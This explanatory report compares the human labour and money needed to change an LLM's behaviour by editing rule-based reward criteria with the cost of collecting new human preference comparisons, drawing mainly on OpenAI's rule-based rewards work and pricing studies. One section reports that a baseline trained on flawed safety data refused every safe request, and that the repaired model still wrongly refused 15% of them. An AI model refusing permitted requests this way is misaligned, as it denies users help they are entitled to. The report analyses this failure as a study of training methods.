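# What it costs to change a reward rule, compared with collecting new human comparisons

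## What is being changed when a reward rule is edited?

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Companies then train it further to make it an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes a response to a request, some procedure gives the response a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more likely. Each scored response is called a *rollout*. A training run produces far too many rollouts for people to score by hand, so developers need an automatic stand-in for human judgement. When they want the model to behave differently, they change the stand-in and train again.

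Developers commonly build a reward signal in one of two ways. They can collect people's choices between responses and train a second model to predict those choices, or they can write down what a good response contains and use a language model to check for it. Carrying out a decision such as "refusals should no longer contain an apology" takes quite different work in each case.

### From instructions to comparisons to a reward

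The standard account of the comparison route is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, who built OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to one request at a time. Ranking four responses gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. Each pair is a *human comparison*, meaning a person's judgement of which of two or more responses to a prompt is better. Ratings also count if one can derive a ranking from them.

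The team then trained a *reward model* on the comparisons. This is a model that takes in a request and a response and returns a single score. For each pair, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the response the person preferred, $y_l$ the other one, $r$ the score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred response pulls ahead. In the last step the language model answered about 31,000 requests that carried no human labels at all, and the reward model scored its answers.

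The rule is a sentence in the contractors' instructions. Nobody writes it directly into the reward, so the model learns it only from the pattern in many thousands of choices. Some of the rule is lost in this process. The contractors' *inter-rater agreement* (how often independent judges reach the same verdict on the same material) was about 73%.

### From criteria to a grader to a reward

The alternative starts from a *criterion*, a written statement about a response that a grader can judge true or false, or score. A *rubric* is a set of criteria, often weighted, that work together to score a response. The *grader* is a language model that takes in a response and a criterion and returns a *verdict*: one judgement of one criterion on one response. (People give verdicts too, when they check the grader.) Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language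 Models*, describe a field that has grown quickly since 2022, but the basic reward is still a weighted sum. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested a plain version. Their model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, a grader checked them, and each response earned

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion.

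OpenAI's version, described in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), covers how a chatbot should refuse unsafe requests and avoid refusing safe ones. Its criteria are short true-or-false "propositions", such as "Response contains a short apology". A table of rules lists which propositions an ideal refusal must satisfy and which it must avoid. The grader gives a probability for each proposition, and a small linear formula converts the probabilities into a reward. The team added this reward to the score from an ordinary reward model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness, so the method replaces only the comparisons about safety.

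Because a grader can be wrong, developers tune it and measure its accuracy with a *gold set* of responses that trusted people have labelled. Mu and colleagues labelled the 518 responses in their gold set themselves.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) combined written rules with comparisons in *Constitutional AI*. They wrote roughly ten principles and had a language model use them to choose the less harmful of two responses. They then trained a reward model on those choices, which took the place of human comparisons about harm, and on human comparisons for helpfulness.

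A *criterion edit* means adding, removing or rewording a criterion, or changing its weight, to change the trained model's behaviour. *AMARIS* (2026), which describes a system for improving rubrics, also lists merging overlapping criteria and splitting compound ones. The amount of text an edit changes varies widely. Mu and colleagues used one list of criteria for all requests. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of about 20,000 medical prompts, and found that a fixed generic list worked worse. Changing a policy in a system like that could mean revising thousands of rubrics.

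### The claim that edits are cheap

OpenAI announced the method in 2024 in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, and wrote that developers can update it quickly by modifying or adding rules, "without the need for extensive retraining". Mu and colleagues conclude that it is "easy to update if the desired model behavior changes". The idea goes back to at least 2022, when one of Bai and colleagues' motives was to shorten iteration time by "obviating the need to collect new human feedback labels when altering the ...".

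These claims differ slightly. Bai and colleagues were writing about labels, while the sentence in OpenAI's announcement is about training. A developer might need no new labels and still have to pay for a full training run, since editing the reward doesn't change a model until someone trains it on the new reward. OpenAI also didn't define "extensive".

### One change, followed down both routes

The apology is a good test because the written rules in Mu and colleagues' system require one. Under their simplified instruction for requests the model should flatly refuse, annotators give the top score of 7 to a response with a short apology and a statement that the model can't comply, and subtract a point for each flaw. Suppose the developer now wants to remove the apology.

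Before anyone edits the rule or collects new comparisons, somebody has to decide which refusals the change covers. Mu and colleagues separate "hard" refusals, for things like criminal advice, from "soft" refusals, for people who write about harming themselves. Soft refusals must include an apology that acknowledges the person's emotional state. The new rule presumably doesn't cover soft refusals, but that is a policy decision that no grader can make.

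To collect new comparisons, staff next rewrite the annotators' instructions. They have to decide how many points to deduct for an apology, and whether "Unfortunately, I can't help with that" contains one. In the human-data system that Mu and colleagues built as a baseline, annotators who already knew the policy sampled four responses to each request, rated each from 1 to 7, and supplied an ideal response by copying or writing one. Staff audited a sample of the labels each week and revised the instructions where they found gaps. With this method, annotators have to make new judgements of whole responses, even though only the rule about apologies has changed. Staff then train a new reward model, run reinforcement learning again, and have people check the result.

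On the criteria route, the proposition about apologies already exists, and the edit changes it from "required" to "undesired". The developer needs to reverse it because deleting it would not discourage apologies. For example, an invented rubric might have three criteria: the refusal states inability (weight 1.0), avoids judgemental language (0.9) and contains a short apology (0.7). An apologetic refusal that meets all three scores 1, and the same refusal without the apology scores 1.9/2.6, or about 0.73. If the developer deletes the apology criterion, both score 1, and the rubric does nothing to reduce the habit of apologising that the model had before this training. To swap the two scores, the developer needs a criterion that rewards the absence of an apology.

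The gold labels stay correct when the developer reverses the preference about apologies, because they record only whether a response contains one. A person may still want to label some borderline phrases, because the penalty will now fall on them. The original criteria may also need rewriting. In the simplified example that OpenAI published, a single proposition covers both "a short apology and inability to comply". A developer who had written it that way would have to split it first, then check the grader on each half.

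The formula's weights need refitting as well. Mu and colleagues fitted theirs on responses written by a language model, some ideal and some deliberately flawed, which were ranked by the rules. All the old "ideal" refusals contain an apology, so the developer has to generate new ones. The ideal responses also served as examples for the imitation stage before reinforcement learning, so leaving them unchanged would teach the model to apologize just before it is trained not to. The helpfulness reward model may also favor apologies, since Mu and colleagues suspect that their helpfulness data encourages politeness in general. People set up and spot-check this work, but they do not rate thousands of responses.

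### What the claim gets right, and where the example flatters it

A comparison records that someone preferred one response to another under the instructions they had at the time, but usually not why. If the preferred refusal had an apology and was also shorter and less preachy, the record doesn't show whether the preference would still hold under the new rule. Comparisons also become less useful as models change, even if the policy stays the same. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter, that they work best when the responses come from the current family of models. A written criterion avoids both problems because it states what is being rewarded and isn't tied to a particular set of responses.

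Mu and colleagues trained a model on outdated safety data, and none of its hard refusals had the ideal style. When they kept the old data and added the rule-based reward, 75% did. They also used the grader's propositions to measure style, so errors common to training and testing may inflate the figure, but those errors are unlikely to explain the whole rise from zero. The written rules overrode the outdated comparisons, but the model had to be trained again.

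A comparison dataset can sometimes be repaired without collecting new comparisons. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety data refused every safe request in their evaluation set, because the data held too few examples of bad refusals. They fixed the data by hand, swapping in refusals from a list of about 50, and did not ask annotators to start again. Something similar might work for apologies, by cutting the apology out of each old refusal and marking the shortened version as better. This relies on a program being able to find an apology, which also makes the criterion easy to grade. The apology is therefore an easy case both for editing the rule and for repairing the data.

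*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a larger change that OpenAI made a year later. The company stopped asking whether a user's request sought advice on wrongdoing and began asking whether the model's response would materially lower the barrier to harm. It rewrote the policy, changed the examples for the imitation stage, and replaced the reward with a product, $r = h \cdot s$, of a helpfulness score and a safety score that each run from 0 to 1. An edit could handle some of this, such as the switch from a hard refusal with nothing added, in the 2024 example rules, to a brief rationale and constructive alternatives, in the 2025 training. But no one can identify "meaningful facilitation" of a crime by looking for a phrase, and gold labels for "contains an apology" don't help.

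### What goes into the count

Editing a reward rule and collecting new comparisons both require deliberation about the policy and testing of the finished model. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already agreed on an updated policy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an account of how the company maintains its public document on model behaviour, gives some idea of what reaching agreement involves. Anyone on staff can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a broad group from across the company approves the final version. To test the finished model, Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on their contractors' preferences, and Mu and colleagues had researchers label responses without knowing which model had written them.

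The costs specific to a criterion edit fall under five lines.

| Cost line | What it covers | For the apology |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Wording the criterion, setting its scope and weight | Reverse one proposition; exempt self-harm conversations or not |
| Gold labels | Trusted people's verdicts on sample responses | Mostly reusable; new labels for borderline phrases |
| Prompts | Requests that bring out the behaviour, for training and testing | Requests that the model ought to refuse |
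| Grader adjustment | Revising the grader's instructions until its verdicts match the gold set; refitting weights | New weights; new instructions only if the grader misses apologies |
| Computing | Generated examples, grader verdicts, the training run | All of these |

Human effort in any of these lines can be measured by the number of judgements, the hours they take, the money they cost, or the number of people who make them. These measures don't rise and fall in proportion. A contractor who ranks nine responses in one sitting produces 36 comparisons, which is a lot of pairs but not many hours of work. A comparison also isn't equivalent to a verdict on a single response, because checking a refusal for an apology takes a moment, while deciding which of two long answers is better may take several minutes. A developer who replaces a large pool of contractors with a few specialists could cut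 the number of judgements by 90% and still pay almost as much.

Besides affecting cost, the number of people determines whose reading of the rule the model learns. To test for this, Ouyang and colleagues recruited a separate group of labellers who had produced none of the training data. This group preferred the new models at about the same rate as the original group. In Mu and colleagues' system, researchers from the same team labelled the gold set and carried out the final human evaluation.

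## What does a new round of human comparisons cost?

At published prices, a person's choice between two chatbot responses costs between $0.10 and about $1.55. Ten thousand choices would cost between $1,000 and $15,500, which is a small sum for a company that trains language models. Neither figure is a good estimate of what a developer would pay after changing a rule, because much of the expense lies outside the price per label, and a developer who carefully chooses which pairs to send to people can buy far fewer labels.

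### Prices per label

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimate that a human label costs $0.67 and an AI label $0.06, both at 2023 prices. They based the human figure on Google Cloud's list price for text classification, not on what anyone paid for a comparison. They applied that price, about $0.11 per 50 words, to the 304 words in a typical forum post and two summaries of it. For the AI label, they priced GPT-4 reading about 830 tokens (word fragments) and writing 61, then doubled the result because they asked every question twice, with the summaries in reverse order the second time. They left out the training of annotators, the difference between experts and crowdworkers, and the work of setting up the AI labelling.

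*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues at Tencent, 2024) reports a price of 6.3 yuan (a little under $0.90) for a pair labelled by three annotators. GPT-3.5 labelled all nine responses to a prompt for 0.32 yuan. The paper puts the cost of having humans label the same nine responses at about 150 yuan, although they form 36 pairs, which would cost 227 yuan at 6.3 yuan each. On either figure the AI was hundreds of times cheaper, but human checkers agreed with only 59% of its choices, and with 48% on multiple-choice questions. Training a model on those labels lowered the rate at which it satisfied human evaluators by 4.6 percentage points. When the team gave the labeller standard answers to check against, agreement rose to 68%, at a cost of only 0.35 yuan per prompt. With that change and some extra data on harmful requests, training raised the satisfaction rate by 2.1 points.

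*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest human price, $0.083 per item, against $0.001 for GPT-5.2. Six crowdworkers, paid £9 an hour, checked German TikTok comments for anti-immigrant hostility. The comments had a median length of 14 words, and the workers answered up to two yes-or-no questions about each. Labelling 5,000 comments cost $416, while GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 for $28. Some comments went to several workers, so the workers made about 8,150 judgements in 26 paid hours, or one every eleven or twelve seconds. Nobody can read and compare two long chatbot answers that quickly, so the figure is a better guide to the price of a simple judgement on one criterion.

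Recent prices for human comparisons are scarce. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with each pair taking between ten seconds and five minutes. Fewer than 20 annotators worked at 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. They had to use a search engine for anything that needed fact-checking and have a language model run any code. The pairs came from public datasets, so the developers didn't have to find requests or generate responses. A developer with a new rule would often have to, because old responses may not differ in the way the rule addresses.

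*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, November 2026) uses a price of $1.30 per human comparison, based on a 2022 red-teaming project at Anthropic in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. Anthropic spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers and got 39,000 to 45,000 samples, which works out at $1.30 to $1.55 each. An AI-made pair cost $0.010 for chat and $0.019 for summaries, and nearly all of that went on a judge model that voted 32 times on every pair.

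The team then trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the data each budget could buy. For $1,000 they got 769 human comparisons, which barely made the models more helpful, while a few hundred dollars of AI-made data brought the models close to the best results such data could produce. At $13,000, or 10,000 comparisons, human data beat the AI-made data on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it did not beat it on summarisation for any of them. Training on 230 human-labelled summaries cut a model's win rate against reference summaries from 41% to 20%, and it took about 6,000 of them, at $7,800, to bring the rate back to its starting level.

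These experiments suggest that a few hundred human comparisons may bring no improvement. However, they tested general helpfulness and summary quality, which a judge model can already recognise fairly well. They don't show whether it could label responses according to a policy that a company adopted last week.

### Instructions, audits and discarded data

A smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and runs for roughly six weeks, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He doesn't say how many comparisons that buys, so the price per comparison is unknown. The buyer and vendor first agree on intricate instructions that cover many corner cases. The vendor then delivers the data in weekly batches. The early batches are for calibration, and buyers expect to throw out a larger share of them than of later ones. If things go well, the data visibly improves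 the model by the fourth or fifth week. Lambert thinks companies have probably "wasted" millions of dollars on comparisons that no final model used.

Vendors also schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, so a developer who changes a rule can't expect new labels the same week. A company that already employs trained annotators would get them sooner, and one rule probably doesn't need a whole contract, but the annotators still have to learn the new instructions.

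Even experienced annotators can still need instructions clarified. The annotators for OpenAI's human-data baseline had spent several months labelling similar safety prompts, but Mu and colleagues had to keep explaining, with examples, what they meant by "diverse" responses during collection. In one of their experiments, some annotators favoured responses to people talking about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Correcting an instruction improves only later labels, so staff have to discard the earlier ones, pay to have them redone, or keep them as they are. With a grader, staff can apply a corrected instruction to all the data at once.

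Skipping the audits would save money, but it can change the labels substantially. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked at which annotators gave inconsistent answers in existing datasets. Removing the most inconsistent ones flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

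### How OpenAI's human data taught a model to refuse everything

Good labels can still make a bad dataset, as Mu and colleagues found with the first version of their baseline, the model that refused every safe request. The annotators' instructions called for diverse responses but didn't specify how often the four responses to a safe request should include a refusal. Only a third of the safe requests had a refusal as a bad example. The dataset had about as many requests that the model should flatly refuse as safe ones, and for those a refusal was the winning response. In the reward model's training data, refusals therefore won about three times as often as they lost.

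The reward model learned to score a refusal of a safe request almost as highly as a helpful answer, so refusing barely lowered the language model's reward. The language model got a perfect safety score, since a model that refuses everything never produces anything harmful. The safety comparisons made up only about 1% of the reward model's data, but they were enough to cause the problem. The team discovered it only after the reinforcement learning run, so the mistake wasted a reward model and a training run as well as the flawed data.

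For every safe request, the team swapped in a refusal from the list of about 50. This took little human labour, because nobody has to rate a refusal of a safe request to know that it is bad. In effect, the team used a rule to fix the human data, but they still had to retrain both models.

The repaired model was still cautious. When researchers checked its answers by hand, it had wrongly refused 15% of safe requests, compared with 3% for the model with rule-based rewards and 2% for a model with no safety data. But it produced no unsafe content, while the rule-based model did in about 3% of cases. Better initial instructions or a second round of collection might well have closed part of the gap. The baseline fairly represents what a capable team gets when it collects safety comparisons for a new experiment, but human comparisons can do better.

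### Sending only some pairs to people

According to another chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, academic studies find that AI-labelled comparisons perform about as well as human ones, yet frontier labs still treat human preference data as a "competitive moat". Developers can also use both kinds of comparison, and how much they save depends heavily on how they combine them.

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair from a written description of what people want. They trained a reward model on those labels and ranked the pairs by how strongly the model agreed with each label. Pairs at the bottom were probably mislabelled, so they automatically flipped the labels on the lowest-ranked pairs and sent the next-lowest to people. They then retrained the model, counting each human label four times and leaving out many of the doubtful AI labels,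 and repeated the process.

| | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that people labelled | 6% | 7% |
| Accuracy of GPT-4o's labels alone | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy of the reward model after targeted human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Final model's win rate, all-human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Final model's win rate, targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |

The win rates compare the model with itself before preference training, as judged by another language model. When the team used the same number of human labels on randomly chosen chat pairs, the win rate was only 52.5%. Banerjee and colleagues gained nothing from splitting a $13,000 budget between human and AI-made data, and Lee and colleagues saw no improvement when they added AI labels to human ones. This may be because neither team aimed its human labels at the AI's mistakes.

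The accuracy figures probably overstate the gain that real annotators would give. Xu and colleagues reused labels from two existing datasets instead of hiring annotators. They first trained a reward model on all the human labels, flipped the 20 to 25% that it disagreed with, and treated the result as the truth. Labels changed to agree with one reward model are easier for another to match. The win rates are less affected by this, but the models behind them learned from the same altered labels.

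The Allen Institute for AI needed a larger human share. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) reports that a mix of about 37% human labels and the rest from GPT-4 beat the fully human-labelled version of the institute's MultiPref dataset on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref has 10,461 pairs with four human judgements on each, two of them from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. The researchers trained reward models on different mixes and fitted a formula that predicts a mix's score from the kinds of pairs people labelled. They could then search for a good mix without training a model on every candidate.

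Human labels helped most on requests that were moderately sensitive or moderately complex, and the institute found similar patterns on several other preference datasets. Easy pairs may not need human labels, and very hard ones may be as hard for people as for the AI. A change to a refusal rule mostly concerns sensitive requests, so it might need a higher share of human labels than average. To fit the formula, the institute needed both human and AI labels for the whole dataset, so the savings start only with the next dataset.

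*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the cost of human comparisons could fall further. The method, developed at Google DeepMind, selects responses to compare based on where the reward model is uncertain, and updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched ordinary training on 200,000. However, a simulator made all the choices, using a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro that needs no instructions and is available at any hour. Human annotators would have to keep pace with the training run, which weekly deliveries from a vendor wouldn't allow, so a developer can't yet budget for these savings.

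### What to set beside an edit

Collecting 10,000 comparisons under a new rule would cost a developer $1,000 to $15,500 with human labels, at $0.10 to $1.55 each, or $100 to $200 with AI labels, at $0.01 to $0.02 each.

| Share that people label | Human comparisons | Human labels | AI labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | $1,000–15,500 | none | $1,000–15,500 |
| 37% | 3,700 | $370–5,700 | $60–130 | $430–5,900 |
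| 7% | 700 | $70–1,100 | $90–190 | $160–1,300 |

The bottom row is probably too optimistic. Xu and colleagues used large datasets of 161,000 and 93,000 pairs, so their 6% and 7% came to roughly 9,700 and 6,500 human labels. Those results don't show that 700 would be enough for a smaller round. But a single rule should be easier to learn than helpfulness in general, so a few thousand well-chosen human comparisons seems a reasonable guess. Those would cost several thousand dollars at most, excluding instructions, audits, new responses or another reward model.

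The AI labels in a mixed scheme also take setup work, because somebody has to write down the new rule for the labeller and check that the labeller applies it correctly. When Hakimi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 one overall question about each comment, it flagged 30% as hostile. When they split the question in two, it flagged 22%, almost exactly the rate in the comments that several people had labelled. They could tell which version was right only because they had those human labels. A developer who edits a criterion also writes the rule precisely, splits it into parts and tests it against trusted labels, so even the cheapest way to collect new comparisons includes a good part of the work of an edit.

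## How much human labour did OpenAI's rule-based rewards use?

OpenAI's rule-based rewards needed 518 human-labelled responses, according to Mu and colleagues. Their baseline, trained on human safety data, needed about 27,000, or 52 times as many. Their 2024 paper describes the best-documented case of a company replacing human comparisons with written criteria. When it was published, OpenAI had been using the method in its products since the launch of GPT-4. OpenAI has since changed how its models handle refusals, so the case is now historical.

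The ratio of 52 to 1 overstates the saving. A researcher who labelled one response answered a dozen or more questions about it, while an annotator gave it a single rating. Both methods also relied on a great deal of earlier human work that neither figure includes.

### How the rules become a reward

The system's criteria are 21 yes-or-no statements called propositions. Some describe what a refusal should contain, such as a short apology. Others describe faults, such as insulting the user or giving a reply that doesn't follow from the conversation. Fifteen apply to hard refusals, 18 to soft refusals, and 13 to requests that the model should answer. Mu and colleagues split their policy this way because they found that language models answer one specific question more accurately than they rate a whole response against a long policy.

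For each proposition, the grader reads the request and the response, along with a description of the policy and a few worked examples, and has to answer yes or no. The reward uses the probability of a "yes", so "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" might get 0.98 for containing an apology and 0.01 for being judgemental. The system also multiplies some of these probabilities together to estimate which of five classes the response belongs to, from "ideal" down to "contains disallowed content". The total reward is then

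$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $c$ the response, and $R_{\text{rm}}$ the score from a reward model trained only on human comparisons of helpfulness. Each $\phi_i$ is one of the probabilities, and $w_i$ is its weight. With the five classes included, $N$ is 20 for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for ordinary answers.

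To set the weights, the team had a language model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should flatly refuse, it wrote one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, and one response with the disallowed content. Automatic filters checked that each response had the intended traits, and the model tried again if it didn't. The rules then ranked the four, so nobody had to compare them. For every pair in which $c_a$ ranks above $c_b$, the fitting procedure calculates a hinge loss,

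$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\big)$$

and chooses the weights that make its average as small as possible. The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. If the better response scores 2.0 and the worse one 1.4, the loss is 0.4. A pair that already has a wide enough gap puts no further pressure on the weights, which helps to keep the rules from drowning out the helpfulness score.

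The helpfulness reward model alone could not distinguish an ideal refusal from a rude one, or from a response that gave the user the forbidden material. With the rules added, a worse response outscored the ideal one in 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.5% for soft refusals and 1.5% for requests that the model should answer. These figures measure how well the reward reproduces the rules' rankings of machine-written responses. They don't show whether the grader assessed the responses correctly, so the team needed human labels to check that.

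### What the researchers labelled

The gold set consists of 268 responses to requests the model should answer, 132 to requests calling for a hard refusal, and 118 to requests calling for a soft refusal. A language model generated the conversations to cover the different topics and propositions. Researchers on the team then marked the propositions true or false for each final response.

Mu and colleagues used these labels to tune the grader's instructions by hand, one proposition at a time. A researcher ran the grader over the gold set, checked its accuracy and mistakes, rewrote the instructions to fix the mistakes, and ran it again. They write that reaching high accuracy often took a few rounds.

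The largest grader, a model comparable in size to GPT-4, reached a mean accuracy of 93.6% across the 21 propositions. It did best on threatening language (99.6%) and worst on whether a response was a complete and accurate answer (82.9%), which a grader can't judge without knowing the right answer. More surprisingly, it was wrong about one time in eleven on whether a response contained a short apology, which looks easy to check.

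The high scores for rare faults are less impressive than they look. A much smaller grader also scored 97.6% on threatening language, and if hardly any responses contain threats, a grader can get that score by always answering no. The team also seems to have measured accuracy on the whole gold set, including the responses it had used to tune the instructions, so accuracy on new responses could well be lower.

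### From responses to verdicts

Mu and colleagues count labelled responses, not verdicts, but their tables allow an estimate. If the researchers labelled only the propositions that apply to each type of response, they gave

$$268 \times 13 + 132 \times 15 + 118 \times 18 = 7{,}588$$

verdicts. If they labelled all 21 propositions for every response, they gave $518 \times 21 = 10{,}878$.

The largest grader's accuracies suggest that the lower number, 7,588, is closer. On each of six propositions that matter mostly for soft refusals, its accuracy matches a whole number of correct answers out of 116 (98.28% is 114 out of 116, for example), which is close to the gold set's 118 soft refusals. Its accuracy on judgemental language fits a total of 250, the number of hard and soft refusals combined. The researchers may therefore not have labelled ordinary answers for judgemental language, although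 the reward uses that proposition for those answers too. If they did the same with other propositions, even 7,588 is a little high.

On the other side, annotators rated four responses to each of 6,751 prompts, which makes 27,004 ratings.

| | Rule-based rewards | Human-data baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that people judged | 518 | 27,004 | 52 to 1 |
| Judgements, if researchers labelled only relevant propositions | 7,588 | 27,004 | 3.6 to 1 |
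| Judgements, if researchers labelled every proposition | 10,878 | 27,004 | 2.5 to 1 |

These totals assume that one person judged each item once and that the team threw nothing away. They also leave out the annotators' work in deciding which type of response each prompt called for and in copying or writing an ideal response each time. Counting the decisions alone raises the ratio to between 3.1 and 4.4. Four rated responses form six pairs, so one could also count the same ratings as up to 40,500 human comparisons, and this choice of unit can change the apparent saving far more than any detail of the method.

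The count of the researchers' labour leaves out the tuning rounds. At 93.6% accuracy, the grader's verdicts differ from the researchers' on about 480 of 7,588, and presumably differed on many more before tuning. Someone who reviewed the mistakes in each of three rounds would have read at least 1,400, and would still have had to work out how to reword the instructions.

### From verdicts to hours

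A yes-or-no verdict on a short refusal should take less time than a rating from 1 to 7, but the researchers had to give many verdicts on each response, and a long checklist can take longer than one overall judgement. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to assess legal work written by a language model. The lawyers took a median of 4.73 minutes to score one piece of work against a full rubric and 1.92 minutes to choose the better of two. Legal memos are much longer than refusals and the rubrics were demanding, so these times don't apply directly to refusals, but they show that splitting a judgement into small parts doesn't necessarily make it quicker.

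Mu and colleagues don't report how long their labelling took, so any figure in hours is a guess. The crowdworkers Hakimi and colleagues hired to check short comments took eleven or twelve seconds per judgement. At that speed, labelling the gold set would take 24 to 35 hours. At the lawyers' speed of 4.73 minutes per response, it would take 41 hours. Both estimates amount to roughly a week of one researcher's time.

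The whole dataset took about 225 hours if the annotators needed two minutes for each prompt and its four responses, and about 560 hours if they needed five. The human-data baseline would then have needed between 5 and 23 times as many hours as the gold set. That is a real saving, and this range is probably a better guide than either the 52 or the 2.5, but it doesn't account for a researcher's time costing more per hour than an annotator's.

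Earlier rule-based systems used far more human labelling. For Sparrow, a 2022 chatbot from DeepMind, developers collected more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations and trained a model to detect when the chatbot broke its rules. The main change in OpenAI's version was that a general language model could already apply most of the rules when given good instructions, so people needed to check how it interpreted them but no longer had to teach it from scratch.

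### The human work that came before

The largest human contribution to the reward is the helpfulness reward model, $R_{\text{rm}}$ in the formula. Safety comparisons were only about 1% of the data for the baseline's reward model, so the rules replaced only that share of the human comparisons, and the method still depended on the rest. Both approaches needed those remaining comparisons, so they don't affect the ratio between the two. But a developer starting from nothing would need far more human data than the figure of 518 suggests.

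When the team dropped the helpfulness score on safety prompts and rewarded the model with the rules alone, the model refused slightly more safe requests, but its other results barely changed. Training still required the helpfulness score for all other prompts.

The grader also depended on human work. The team had trained this model on examples of helpful conversations, without any safety training, because this kind of model was more precise at spotting disallowed content. A similar model wrote the four responses to each prompt. A company without a strong model of its own would have to rent one, and some commercial models might refuse to write the disallowed examples.

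Both methods used a moderation classifier, a model that detects whether a text asks for or depicts unsafe content, to find suitable prompts. The rule-based method also used automatic labels to decide which type of response each prompt called for, while people made that decision for the baseline. Human labels agreed with the automatic ones on 85% of the prompts automatically marked as safe to answer, 90% of those marked for a hard refusal, and 96% of those marked for a soft refusal. The rule-based method therefore avoided nearly 7,000 human decisions, but it trained on some prompts under what a person would call the wrong rule. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that a developer whose policy covers something no existing classifier detects may need additional work to obtain labels.

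Finally, the team started from a finished but simplified policy that covered four topics: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A production policy would cover more, and each new topic could require its own propositions.

### Labels for testing the finished models

Researchers also labelled data to check whether the trained models behaved as intended. They assigned a policy category to each of 1,338 test prompts, of which 588 called for an answer, 565 for a hard refusal and 185 for a soft refusal. For the human evaluation, they labelled another 353 prompts with the type of response each called for and classified three models' responses to them, 1,059 in total.

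A developer needs this kind of test after either method. Adding the labels for testing a single model to both sides raises each total by about 2,000 and lowers the ratio of judgements to between 2.3 and 3.0. Testing can easily become the largest human task in such a project. When OpenAI replaced its refusal training in 2025, Yuan and colleagues checked the result on 2,000 prompts, with three to five outside reviewers for each pair of responses. That required at least 6,000 reviews. In each review, a person rated the safety of two responses and chose between them twice, once for helpfulness and once for the overall balance.

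The team also used the gold set in the automated evaluation, to choose the probability above which the grader's answer should count as a yes. They then applied the same grader to all the models, including those trained on human data. So some of those 518 labels would have been useful even to a developer who didn't plan to train on rules.

### What the labels bought

The headline result is an F1 score of 97.1 for the rule-based model against 91.7 for the human-data baseline. The score combines two percentages from the human evaluation: $S$, the share of responses without unsafe content, and $U$, the share of safe requests that the model didn't refuse. It is their harmonic mean,

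$$F_1 = \frac{2SU}{S+U}$$

which falls sharply if either one is low. The rule-based model scored about 97% on both. The baseline had a perfect $S$, so it lost entirely because it refused too many safe requests.

The score treats a needless refusal as exactly as bad as an unsafe response, and many developers would not. A model trained without safety data also scores 95.8, well above the human-data baseline and close to the rule-based model. But on a harder set of 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, it avoided unsafe content only 69% of the time, compared with 96% for the rule-based model and nearly 100% for the baseline. The rules achieved most of the safety that the human data did, with far fewer needless refusals, but a developer who cares mainly about preventing unsafe responses could still prefer the human data.

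Training on the human data also produced better refusal style, at least in smaller models. With about 0.5% of the large model's training compute, the human-data baseline used the ideal style in 94% of its hard refusals, compared with 77% for the rule-based model.

Mu and colleagues used these smaller models to test how well human data would work with only as much of it as the gold set contained. They cut the human safety data to 518 responses, kept it balanced across topics and response types, and trained again.

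| Smaller models | F1 | Hard refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 89.9 | 0% |
| Human data, 518 responses | 81.5 | 1% |
| Human data, full set | 85.7 | 94% |
| Rule-based rewards | 94.1 | 77% |

The paper calls the reduced run "slightly worse" than both the rule-based model and the run on the full human data. That is fair for the full human data, but the reduced run is nearly 13 points behind the rule-based model, which is too large a gap to call slight.

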